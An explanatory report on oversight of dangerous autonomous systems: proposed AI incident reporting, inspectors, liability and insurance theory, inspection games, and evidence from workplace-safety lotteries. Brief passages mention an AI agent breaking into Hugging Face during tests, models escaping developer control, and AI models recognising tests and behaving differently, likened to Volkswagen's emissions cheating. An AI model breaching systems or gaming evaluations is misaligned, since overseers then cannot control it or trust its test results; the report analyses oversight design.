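# Safety oversight of dangerous autonomous technologies: committees, inspectors and incident reporting

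## What is proposed, and who could do it

Safety oversight means checking a dangerous activity from outside the organisation that carries it out. Most rich countries have it for nuclear plants, airliners and mines. Some engineers, lawyers and politicians also want it for highly dangerous autonomous systems, which range from factory robots and driverless cars to AI programs that act on their own. They ask for standing safety committees, inspectors with a right of entry, and a legal duty to report incidents. Parts of this are already before the US Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals. People disagree about whether the law should require any of these measures, who would enforce the rules, and who would tell the public whether firms follow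 them.

### What counts as autonomous, and as highly dangerous

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. This definition is broader than "fully autonomous". *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which reserves the term for a system expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. A law limited to fully autonomous systems might not cover any AI product, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, holds that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to complete a task. A person usually monitors it, but it can delete a database before that person notices.

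Developers choose how autonomous an AI agent is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels by the user's role: to operate, collaborate, advise, approve or only observe. The same model with the same tools can be set to any level. They also separate autonomy from the range of things a system can do. A program that runs unwatched all day but can only call a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly harmless, so regulators can't decide which systems to oversee from autonomy alone. Carmakers share a scale with six levels of driving automation, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds no standard equivalent for AI agents and warns that without one, the same rules may apply to very different systems.

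An autonomous system is highly dangerous because of some mixture of properties, including the size of the harm it could cause, its speed, and the risk to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, sets a threshold for the size of the harm. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in ways that include an AI model escaping its developer's control. On speed, *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*, describes a robotic anti-aircraft cannon that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, firing dozens of rounds in less than a second, which is too fast for a supervisor to react. Outsiders are people who neither bought the system nor work beside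 it, such as the occupants of a car that a driverless vehicle hits.

The last property is behaviour that the maker did not specify. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) calls this underspecification, meaning that the operator supplies a goal and the system works out how to reach it. It matters more when the system can act on its decisions without a person's involvement. An agent can hack a website directly, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) points out, whereas a chatbot that writes malicious code relies on a person to run it.

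Few systems have all four. Schneier and Ottenheimer count 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year, and none of the accidents they describe would come near the bill's threshold of 50. Frequent small accidents and rare enormous ones may both call for oversight, but researchers can count only the frequent kind, which is much of the reason the argument is hard to judge.

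### Committees, inspectors and incident reports

A safety committee is a standing group of experts, separate from the people who run the project, that reviews hazards and advises or decides. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) suggests Britain's Climate Change Committee as a possible pattern for AI. That committee, created by a 2008 Act, is independent of the government, answers to Parliament and draws on several disciplines. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in American nuclear power, is a closer parallel. A committee can question a design before anyone builds it, and can pursue a single concern for years across many sites. Its weakness is that it relies largely on documents that others supply.

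Inspectors have a right to enter sites, examine them and demand records, so they can find problems such as a valve that was recorded as replaced but wasn't. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has legal authority over safety and security at nuclear sites, had about 671 staff and spent about £90 million in 2022, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Even so, inspectors do not see a site every day.

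Incident reporting covers the time between inspections. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or escaped its limits, and a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Deadlines can be short. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Pooled reports can reveal that several firms have had the same fault, which each thought was a one-off. This depends on people noticing faults and being willing to report them, which is why aviation lets crews report in confidence. It also requires a shared understanding of what to report. One work reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) advises AI developers to settle that before anything goes wrong.

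### The argument in five premises

1. *The firm does not bear the whole harm.* When a system injures bystanders, or does more damage than its owner can pay for, others carry part of the cost. The owner therefore has too little reason to prevent it.
2. *Outsiders cannot see the risk.* The firm holds the logs and knows how often its system nearly failed. Customers, neighbours and judges learn what it discloses. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident of May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, perhaps because the scope of the European reporting duty is unclear.
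3. *Waiting for disasters is too costly.* Societies have often written safety rules after a catastrophe. If the next one could be very large, the lesson costs too much.
4. *Dedicated bodies reduce the risk.* Committees, inspectors and reporting duties bring out hazards that firms would otherwise miss or leave alone, and they prevent more harm than they cost.
5. *Autonomy makes each of these problems worse.* Responsibility is harder to trace when no person chose the action, the reasons for the action are harder to read, and the harm arrives sooner.

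Someone can accept that firms shift costs, that outsiders lack information and that disasters are a poor way to learn, and still doubt that an inspectorate would help. Only premise 4 connects these problems to an inspectorate, and most of the useful evidence concerns that premise. Premise 5 is also awkward for the proposal's supporters. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. That is a reason to want inspectors, but also to expect them to find less.

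Schneier and Ottenheimer put most of this argument into a few pages. They begin in 1979 at a Ford casting plant, where a one-ton robot struck and killed Robert Williams, aged 25, who had climbed into a storage rack because the machine seemed slow. Their history is one of rules that followed disasters: boiler rules after the Grover Shoe Factory explosion of 1905, sprinklers and emergency exits after the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, lifeboats and ships' radios after the *Titanic*. Aviation is their best case, since investigators examine every airline crash closely and the findings lead to new equipment and procedures. They also accuse large technology companies of pushing the cost of their own shortcomings onto society, and cite a report that OpenAI lobbied European officials to keep models like ChatGPT out of the "high risk" category. (By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for national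 rules itself, including independent assessment and incident reporting, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.)

The essay makes a good case that rules tend to arrive late, but offers less evidence that they work. Its examples are disasters that did lead to rules, and it gives no accident rates from before and after. The Ford robot is a borderline case under the definition because it moved without anyone's approval but chose very little. The man it killed was also an employee rather than an outsider. The essay calls for clearer regulation, clear legal responsibility for what robots do, and expert scrutiny of accidents, but it doesn't specifically ask for a committee or an inspectorate.

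### Four jobs and seven candidates

"Enforcement" tends to cover four jobs: setting rules, inspecting firms to see whether they comply, punishing those that do not, and investigating accidents to learn why they happened. One body can do several of these, but combining them can cause problems. Staff talk less freely to an investigator who can fine their employer, so some schemes offer a safe harbour, which promises reduced or no penalties to those who report promptly and truthfully. An agency that also sets the rules may have to find fault with itself when it investigates an accident.

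The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would divide oversight among several bodies. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules and license private verifiers. The largest developers would each have to retain a verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The US Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who opt in, could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce would have the separate power to stop a model, through orders that would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless renewed on a fresh finding. Developers would publish a redacted version of their yearly audit, and Congress's auditor would report on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, but the Office of Rep. Trahan names nobody in its summary to investigate why an incident happened. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)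 report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a new cross-party caucus in the House intends to do some of that investigation itself, and that Trahan is reworking the bill.

Seven kinds of body could take on one or more of these jobs.

A **specialist state agency** is the obvious candidate. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that those on domestic safety present the US nuclear and aviation regulators as possible blueprints. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes bills that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until it is fully staffed. Such agencies build up deep knowledge, but they are expensive. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority cost about £140 million in 2022, while the government's AI taskforce had a one-off £100 million in 2023 to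 cover 18 months. An agency that oversees only one industry also risks regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve that industry.

A **general regulator** would add this oversight to its existing work. US workplace-safety law has covered industrial robots in this way since 1970. For AI, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. Another bill would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that sponsors introduced this second bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent in one of its own tests had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.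 These agencies already exist and have security clearances, but AI would compete with their other work.

**Third-party auditors** are outside organisations that check a firm against a standard, usually for a fee from that firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that with such auditors the public would not have to trust companies "grading their own homework", or rely entirely on governments for technical skill and agility. But the fee gives the auditor a reason to please the firm. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the sponsor of the NSA bill, says outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, and the campaign group ARI holds that no arrangement of private assurers can substitute for public authority. Some of the works in Hatz's review propose that private firms audit governance and security while a public body runs the safety-critical tests of models.

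An **industry body** knows the machinery best. American mechanical engineers standardized boiler design, and a robot makers' association has developed robot-safety standards since 1974. Without legal authority, though, such a body cannot fine a company that ignores its standards.

**Insurers** have a financial reason to inspect a nuclear plant before covering it and to charge more if it is badly run, at least while the possible loss is small enough to insure. Nuclear liability law often puts all liability on the plant's operator, caps it, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

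**Courts** mostly act after harm has occurred, by awarding damages, but they could also act before it. Under a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge is independent of both sides but relies on the evidence they present.

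The last proposal is an **international inspectorate** modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one alongside national regulators. A developer might have to submit a safety case to these regulators, which is a documented argument that its training run is acceptably safe. Hatz finds the idea of an international inspectorate popular and heavily criticised. Software is harder to track than uranium, governments do not agree on the danger, and the IAEA has had its own trouble with enforcement.

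### Rival views, and the evidence that could settle them

Some opponents think liability is enough, because a firm that must compensate its victims will look for the best precautions and knows its own system better than any inspector. Others say it is too early for rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took something like this view when he vetoed a 2024 bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Still others object that oversight protects incumbents, who can afford the audits and help write the standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours regulation, sees a danger in tailoring it too closely to established companies.

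Some argue that voluntary checks adapt faster than law. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and in September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him that provides for internal and external auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that none of the sectors it examined, including medicines, aviation and nuclear energy, treats self-regulation as sufficient. This shows what governments chose, but not how well self-regulation would have worked.

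Several kinds of evidence bear on these disputes. Economic theory can identify when the threat of damages is enough to make a company careful, and when inspection or self-reporting is also needed, but not whether those conditions hold in a given industry. Researchers can test that with experiments that randomly vary who is inspected or who pays the auditor. This isolates the effect of each change, though usually in settings very different from an AI laboratory. Historical records of boilers, mines and aircraft show whether deaths fell after inspections began, but engineering was improving in the same years, so advances such as better steel may account for any decline.

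Accident inquiries examine in detail how oversight failed, but provide little evidence about the years when it worked. A committee's records show what it advised and whether anyone followed the advice. Incident databases are hard to interpret because a rising count can mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Robots and driverless cars already in service provide data from actual use around the public. The AI agent incidents of 2026 involve systems closer to those now in dispute, but there are few of them, and according to Baker Botts in November, no disclosed incident at a leading laboratory had caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Surveys can show whom the public trusts to enforce the rules and whether employees say they would report a fault, though it is easier to tell a pollster this than to report a fault to a manager.

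## What economic theory says about inspection, liability and self-reporting

Economists usually start with damages, since courts can award them without inspectors. A firm that expects to pay for every injury it causes has reason to spend on safety as long as a dollar of precaution prevents more than a dollar of harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) names four factors that determine whether regulation could work better than liability: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

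### When the threat of damages is enough

An invented example shows how the conditions work. A firm's autonomous system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. Expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $100 million a year to $20 million, so the precaution is worth $80 million a year to society. But the firm has assets of only $1 billion and cannot lose more than that, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss by only $8 million a year, from $10 million to $2 million. Because that saving is less than the precaution costs, the firm does not take it.

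Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. It doesn't need the full $10 billion to have a financial reason to take the precaution. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for whatever harm it causes, assets of $2.5 billion are enough, because the precaution would then save the firm $20 million a year and pay for itself. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. A careful firm therefore escapes liability altogether, and the threshold drops to $2 billion. This is why Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, finds the problem less pronounced under negligence.

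These figures also assume that a lawsuit is certain. If victims could trace the harm to the firm only half the time, the precaution would save it $4 million instead of $8 million. Courts can correct for this by raising damages. Shavell (2008) explains in a dictionary entry, *liability for accidents*, that if only one harm in four leads to liability, damages should be four times the harm. Raising damages to $40 billion would not help here, because the firm could not pay even $10 billion.

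Regulation has its own weakness, because the regulator may not know how much harm each firm could do. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) describes firms that know their own potential for harm and a regulator that knows only how it varies across the industry, and so must set one standard for everyone. Suppose a second firm runs a similar system that could do only $1 billion of harm. The same precaution is worth $8 million a year there, $12 million less than it costs, so a rule requiring it would waste the difference. Shavell concludes that liability for damages works best alone if victims always sue and firms can always pay. If the threat of damages is very weak, regulation alone works as well as any alternative. In between, he recommends both, with a lower standard than the regulator would set without liability, because the more dangerous firms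 will exceed it for fear of being sued. In an extension of the model, firms may misjudge their own risks. Those that underestimate them take even less care, and a regulator with better information can correct the error.

Administrative costs count against both liability and inspection. Shavell's dictionary entry reports estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive. But liability incurs these costs only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must also visit safe firms.

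Whether these conditions favor liability or inspection depends on the autonomous system. When a driverless car hits someone, the victim knows whom to sue and a large carmaker can pay, so the threat of damages should provide much of the incentive to prevent crashes. An AI agent that corrupts software used by thousands of companies could cause harm that is hard to trace and exceeds its developer's assets. The theoretical case for inspection is much stronger for such an agent, although its developer probably understands it better than inspectors do.

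### Compulsory insurance

When a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, a government can still rely on liability by requiring the firm to buy insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes this for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They would bear strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Following nuclear liability law, Trout would bar victims from suing anyone else and would cap the developer's total liability so that insurers could afford to cover it.

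In the worked example, an insurer that covered the full $10 billion at a premium equal to the expected loss would charge $100 million a year without the precaution and $20 million with it. The firm would therefore save $80 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the precaution, and it would also pay for the risk that remains. Under a safety rule alone, a firm that has taken the precaution bears only $2 million of the remaining $20 million in expected harm, so it may run a system that costs society more than it earns.

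Shavell's paper on judgment-proof firms proves that compulsory full insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and no care at all if they can't. His example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The risk of losing everything it owns would give an uninsured utility some reason to train its operators, but it may not bother once it is covered by an insurer that can't tell good training from bad.

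Trout expects insurers to examine developers closely, because catastrophes are too rare for ordinary claims statistics. Insurers would have to model the causes and send in engineers, as American nuclear insurers do and boiler insurers did before them. They would also have to pool their money to cover such large losses, which would leave no competitors to copy their safety research. Trout also argues that the developers furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium would make them pay for the risk even if they doubt it.

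A low cap on liability would weaken the incentive to take care. If the law capped liability at $1 billion in the worked example, taking the precaution would lower the firm's premium by only $8 million, the same saving as if it had no insurance. The cap would have to be at least $2.5 billion to make the precaution worthwhile for the firm. Existing nuclear arrangements might fall short of that. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum layers of cover under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, as €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states. It also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". In the United States, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the most insurance that the nuclear industry can buy, so the cap depends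 on what insurers will sell rather than on what an accident could cost. Trout has a much higher cap in mind, since he doubts that raising one far above $200 billion would make firms any more careful. He does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

### The inspection game

An inspector can fine a firm for omitting a precaution before any disaster happens, so the firm only has to be rich enough to pay the fine. In the worked example, the firm gains $12 million a year by omitting the precaution, because it avoids the $20 million cost but loses the $8 million the precaution would have saved. If *p* is the probability of an inspection and *F* is the fine, the firm complies only if *pF* is at least $12 million. A $120 million fine is enough if inspectors come one year in ten, but a $1 million fine is too small even if inspection is certain. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1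 million per violation per day would reach the threshold after 12 days if discovery were certain, and after 120 days if the chance of discovery were one in ten.

In this calculation, an inspector arrives with a fixed probability, regardless of how the firm behaves. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this assumption the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Police relax enforcement when drivers stop speeding, which leads drivers to speed again. An inspectorate and a firm could fall into the same cycle. If the firm always complies, inspection wastes money, so the inspector stops coming. The firm then stops complying, and the inspector returns.

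In the only stable outcome, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The inspector must come just often enough that the firm does equally well by violating or complying, so the frequency of inspection equals the firm's gain from violating divided by the fine. The firm must violate just often enough that the inspector does equally well by inspecting or staying away, so the frequency of violation equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's gain from catching a violation. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) derives both formulas and suggests that the inspector's gain might be better career prospects or the satisfaction of having caught someone.

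Let an inspection cost $1 million and a catch be worth $20 million to the inspectorate. The results are as follows.

| Case | Years with an inspection | Years with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $120 million | 10% | 5% |
| Fine doubled to $240 million | 5% | 5% |
| Fine of $120 million, but a subsidy halves the gain from violating | 5% | 5% |
| Fine of $120 million, but an inspection costs half as much | 10% | 2.5% |
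| Fine of $1 million | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows Tsebelis's conclusion that a higher fine leads to fewer inspections but leaves the firm's behaviour unchanged, because the fine does not appear in the formula for violations. He accepts that drivers facing a higher fine may slow down at first, until the police notice and check less often. Rewards for good behaviour fail for the same reason, but cheaper inspections do reduce violations.

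Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that this result disappears if the authority moves first, by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. With a $120 million fine, a law requiring inspections in slightly more than 10% of years would make compliance the firm's best choice every year. Sticking to the announced rate is difficult because an inspectorate that never catches anyone is an easy target for budget cuts. A schedule written into statute is harder to abandon than one the agency sets for itself.

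They also object that Tsebelis allows only two choices, to violate or to comply, when most firms can choose how much to spend. They argue that even with a fixed set of choices, only small changes in the penalty leave behaviour unchanged. Franckx confirms this, and the last row of the table gives an example. At $1 million the firm violates every year and pays the fine, so raising it to $120 million changes the firm's behaviour greatly. Tsebelis's result applies when both fines are already large enough to stop the firm from violating every year. People also may not reason as he supposes. Laboratory experiments by Rauhut and Junker, in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), suggest that punishment does deter, because people think only a few steps ahead.

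### What makes a firm confess

Inspections are cheaper if firms report their own failures. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority does not have to find violators who come forward, and those violators face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. A firm that cares only about money confesses if the penalty for confessing is no more than the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty when caught.

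Suppose an authority discovers one in five hidden incidents and fines the firm $50 million for each. A firm that hides an incident then expects to pay $10 million on average, so it will report the incident if the penalty for doing so is no higher than that. Setting the penalty for self-reporting at exactly $10 million keeps the deterrent as strong as before and saves the authority an investigation. If firms that report themselves must pay the full $50 million, none will do so. If they pay nothing, a firm could break a rule on purpose and then avoid the fine by reporting itself. A safe harbour that covers honest mistakes but not deliberate violations limits this problem, provided that investigators can tell them apart.

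Firms have less reason to report near misses, which usually leave no victim to complain. The chance of discovery may be as low as 1%, and silence then costs the firm only $500,000 on average. A report may also bring bad publicity, lost customers and private lawsuits, none of which a regulator can waive. If those cost the firm $2 million, it keeps quiet even when the regulator promises no penalty. The regulator could raise the fine for concealment to $200 million, or it could raise the chance of discovery by sending inspectors. On this theory, reporting duties and inspections support each other, and a legislature that chose the reporting duty alone because it was cheap would probably get few reports of near misses.

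### Capture and "normal accidents"

The inspection game takes the inspector's motives as given, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can keep rivals out and prices up. A few firms with a lot at stake are more likely to organise than millions of people who each lose a little. A safety inspector may also hope for a job at the firm, or depend on its engineers to explain the machinery.

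Under the formula for violations, if the gain from catching a violation drops from $20 million to $2 million because inspectors do not want to upset a future employer, violations rise from 5% of years to 50%. Franckx proves that once the gain falls below the $1 million cost of an inspection, no inspections take place and the firm never complies, whatever the fine.

Stigler's theory fits rules on prices and licences better than safety rules, which cost the industry money, but it lends support to the complaint that oversight protects incumbents. The theory doesn't favour private auditors either, because the firm pays them. The lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1991 that public-interest groups should be able to see the same information as the regulator and challenge the regulator. Publishing inspection findings would help in a similar way, because an inspector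 who overlooked a fault would risk embarrassment.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's objection would hold even if every inspector were honest. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices add parts, and with them new ways to fail. If 20 firms like the one in the worked example all took the precaution and operated for 25 years, the chance of at least one $10 billion disaster would still be about 63%, assuming independent risks.

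Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought that chemical plants and airlines were worth improving. His argument therefore supports a safety committee that can refuse a project more strongly than it supports inspectors who supervise the project once it is running.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow with case studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" had very few serious accidents, although all were complex and tightly coupled. Their staff trained constantly, duplicated important checks and treated small errors as warnings. In an emergency, whoever knew most could make the decision, regardless of rank. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found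 a series of near-disasters, including some that safety systems had helped cause, and judged that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

The dispute is hard to settle because a long safe record is compatible with both theories if the expected failure is rare enough. The Berkeley cases were also organisations that had already succeeded, and the aircraft carriers had no competitors trying to launch a product first. American nuclear power is a more commercial example. After Three Mile Island the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares good practice. Trout cites research that found it very effective. In one case it showed its unheeded warnings to a utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. Trout attributes the institute's success to peer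 pressure, fragile public trust that all the utilities shared, and the constant threat of government action, which is the only one of the three that a legislature can create directly.

### When a system behaves differently under test

Franckx's model assumes that an inspection detects every violation. Manufacturers can evade detection, as Volkswagen did by programming diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. Suppose an inspection of a violating firm detects the violation only one time in five. With the same $120 million fine, inspectors would have to inspect in 50% of years instead of 10% to keep the firm indifferent between complying and violating, and violations would rise from 5% of years to 25%. A better test would reduce violations, but a higher fine would not, for the reason Tsebelis gave.

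Volkswagen's engineers knew that their cars behaved differently in emissions tests, but some AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour without anyone having programmed them to, so the developer may be as mistaken as the inspector. This weakens several of the theories. Shavell's case for liability relies on the firm knowing its own risk better than outsiders do. An insurer can check that a developer ran the agreed tests, but not that the results predict how the model will behave in use, so it may give a discount for a precaution that does not work. Even a generous safe harbour can't get a firm to report a fault it has not found.

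Fines and discounts can still give the developer a reason to look harder for problems. They work best when they depend on evidence the system cannot easily stage for an examiner, such as logs of its ordinary use.

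## What experiments on inspectors and auditors have found

Ordinary accident records can't show whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents. Inspections can look harmful because those workplaces have higher injury rates than others, or useful because their rates tend to fall after a bad year even without a visit. Economists avoid both errors by studying cases in which a lottery or an arbitrary cutoff determined where inspectors went. Most of the studies below concern American workplaces, and the rest polluting factories in India.

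### The California lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from logarithms, are wide, running from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from about 8% to 40% for costs.

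The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of the injuries in the logs that employers keep for inspectors. Presenting the results to Congress, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order the firm to fill them, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries that it only caused to be recorded. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few of them for poor record-keeping.

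Inspected firms were no more likely to close. By 2006, 4.4% of them had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the comparison group. A large loss of jobs is also unlikely, since the confidence interval for employment runs from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. The estimate for sales is less precise, with an interval from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The typical employer in the sample had compensation costs of about $25,000 a year, so a 26% cut would save it and its insurer about $33,000 over five years. Levine also gave Congress a much larger estimate, $98,000 to $197,000, which relies on a survey of executives' estimates of the indirect costs of an injury. The study did not measure what firms spent on repairs. If even the smaller saving exceeds that amount, these firms had been overlooking hazards that were worth fixing for the savings alone, which would support the claim that inspectors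 find problems that firms miss.

Despite its title, the study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers knew which workplaces had won the lottery but not which had entered it and lost. They instead chose comparison firms from the same industry and region, and of similar size where possible. For that reason, the Department of Labor's review of the paper rates its evidence as moderate rather than high. The sample was also limited to single-site firms in one state, with 34 employees on average.

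### Testing the federal programme

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a larger programme, called Site-Specific Targeting. In the original version, which ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA collected injury figures from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces each year. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list for inspection and roughly the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, a computer chose among them at random. Researchers could therefore study both the cutoff in injury rates and the random selection.

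Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for OSHA's primary inspection list, a method called regression discontinuity. In the round of inspections that began in April 2004, for example, a workplace went on the list if it had reported more than 15 cases per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. A workplace slightly above the cutoff is much like one slightly below it, but crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 23 percentage points across all the rounds they studied. If later injuries drop abruptly at the cutoff, the inspections are the likely cause.

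Li and Singleton found that inspected workplaces had about 1.8 fewer of these cases per 100 workers in the first calendar year after a round of inspections, a fall of about 20%. They found no clear effect on the total number of recorded cases, or on any injury rate in later years. They suggest that inspections may have made some injuries milder, so that workers who would have needed a different job needed only medical treatment. They doubt that employers hid cases to avoid another visit, because employers reported their figures before OSHA set the cutoffs, and later inspections rarely led to citations for poor record-keeping.

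*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Department of Labor, found no significant effect. It randomly assigned 2,520 workplaces to receive a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither, and also applied the cutoff method to 7,045 workplaces. The estimates were so imprecise that they could rule out only very large effects, such as an inspection reducing injuries by more than 40%. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as California's. Li and Singleton also found nothing significant when they restricted their own analysis to 2007, the one year of data that Peto and colleagues had used for theirs.

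The federal lottery provides the strongest evidence. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The research plan was published in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever analysis looks best.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* gives a more cautious account of the same lottery, which the foundation funded the researchers to study. In the planned main analysis, winning the lottery reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Among the workplaces that OSHA inspected, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the foundation calls it "highly suggestive but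 not yet strong evidence".

Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arose because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike. Over the four years, winning the lottery raised the chance of having been inspected by only about 50 percentage points on average, and correcting for this would turn the 3% into about 6%. The longer follow-up and differences in the statistical model presumably explain the rest.

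Inspections look like good value even on the cautious estimate. Johnson and colleagues put the cost of a serious injury to society at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of them is worth about $43,000, and preventing 2.4 is worth about $128,000. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

The 20% that Li and Singleton found is closer to these results than it seems. When Johnson and colleagues applied the cutoff method to their own data, they found a fall of about 22% in the following year. That figure covers only workplaces near the cutoff, which may respond more than others, and only the first year, when the effect may be strongest. California's results lasted at least five years, but they came from smaller firms and from compensation claims, whereas the federal studies used employers' own reports. If inspections led employers to record injuries more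 carefully, the federal studies would understate the benefit. Together, the two lotteries suggest that inspecting a dangerous workplace prevents between 4% and 10% of its injuries over several years.

### Choosing where to send inspectors

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), so their choice of workplaces matters a great deal. Johnson and colleagues trained two machine-learning models on half of the lottery data and tested them on the other half, repeating this 250 times with different splits. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and the other predicted how many an inspection would prevent.

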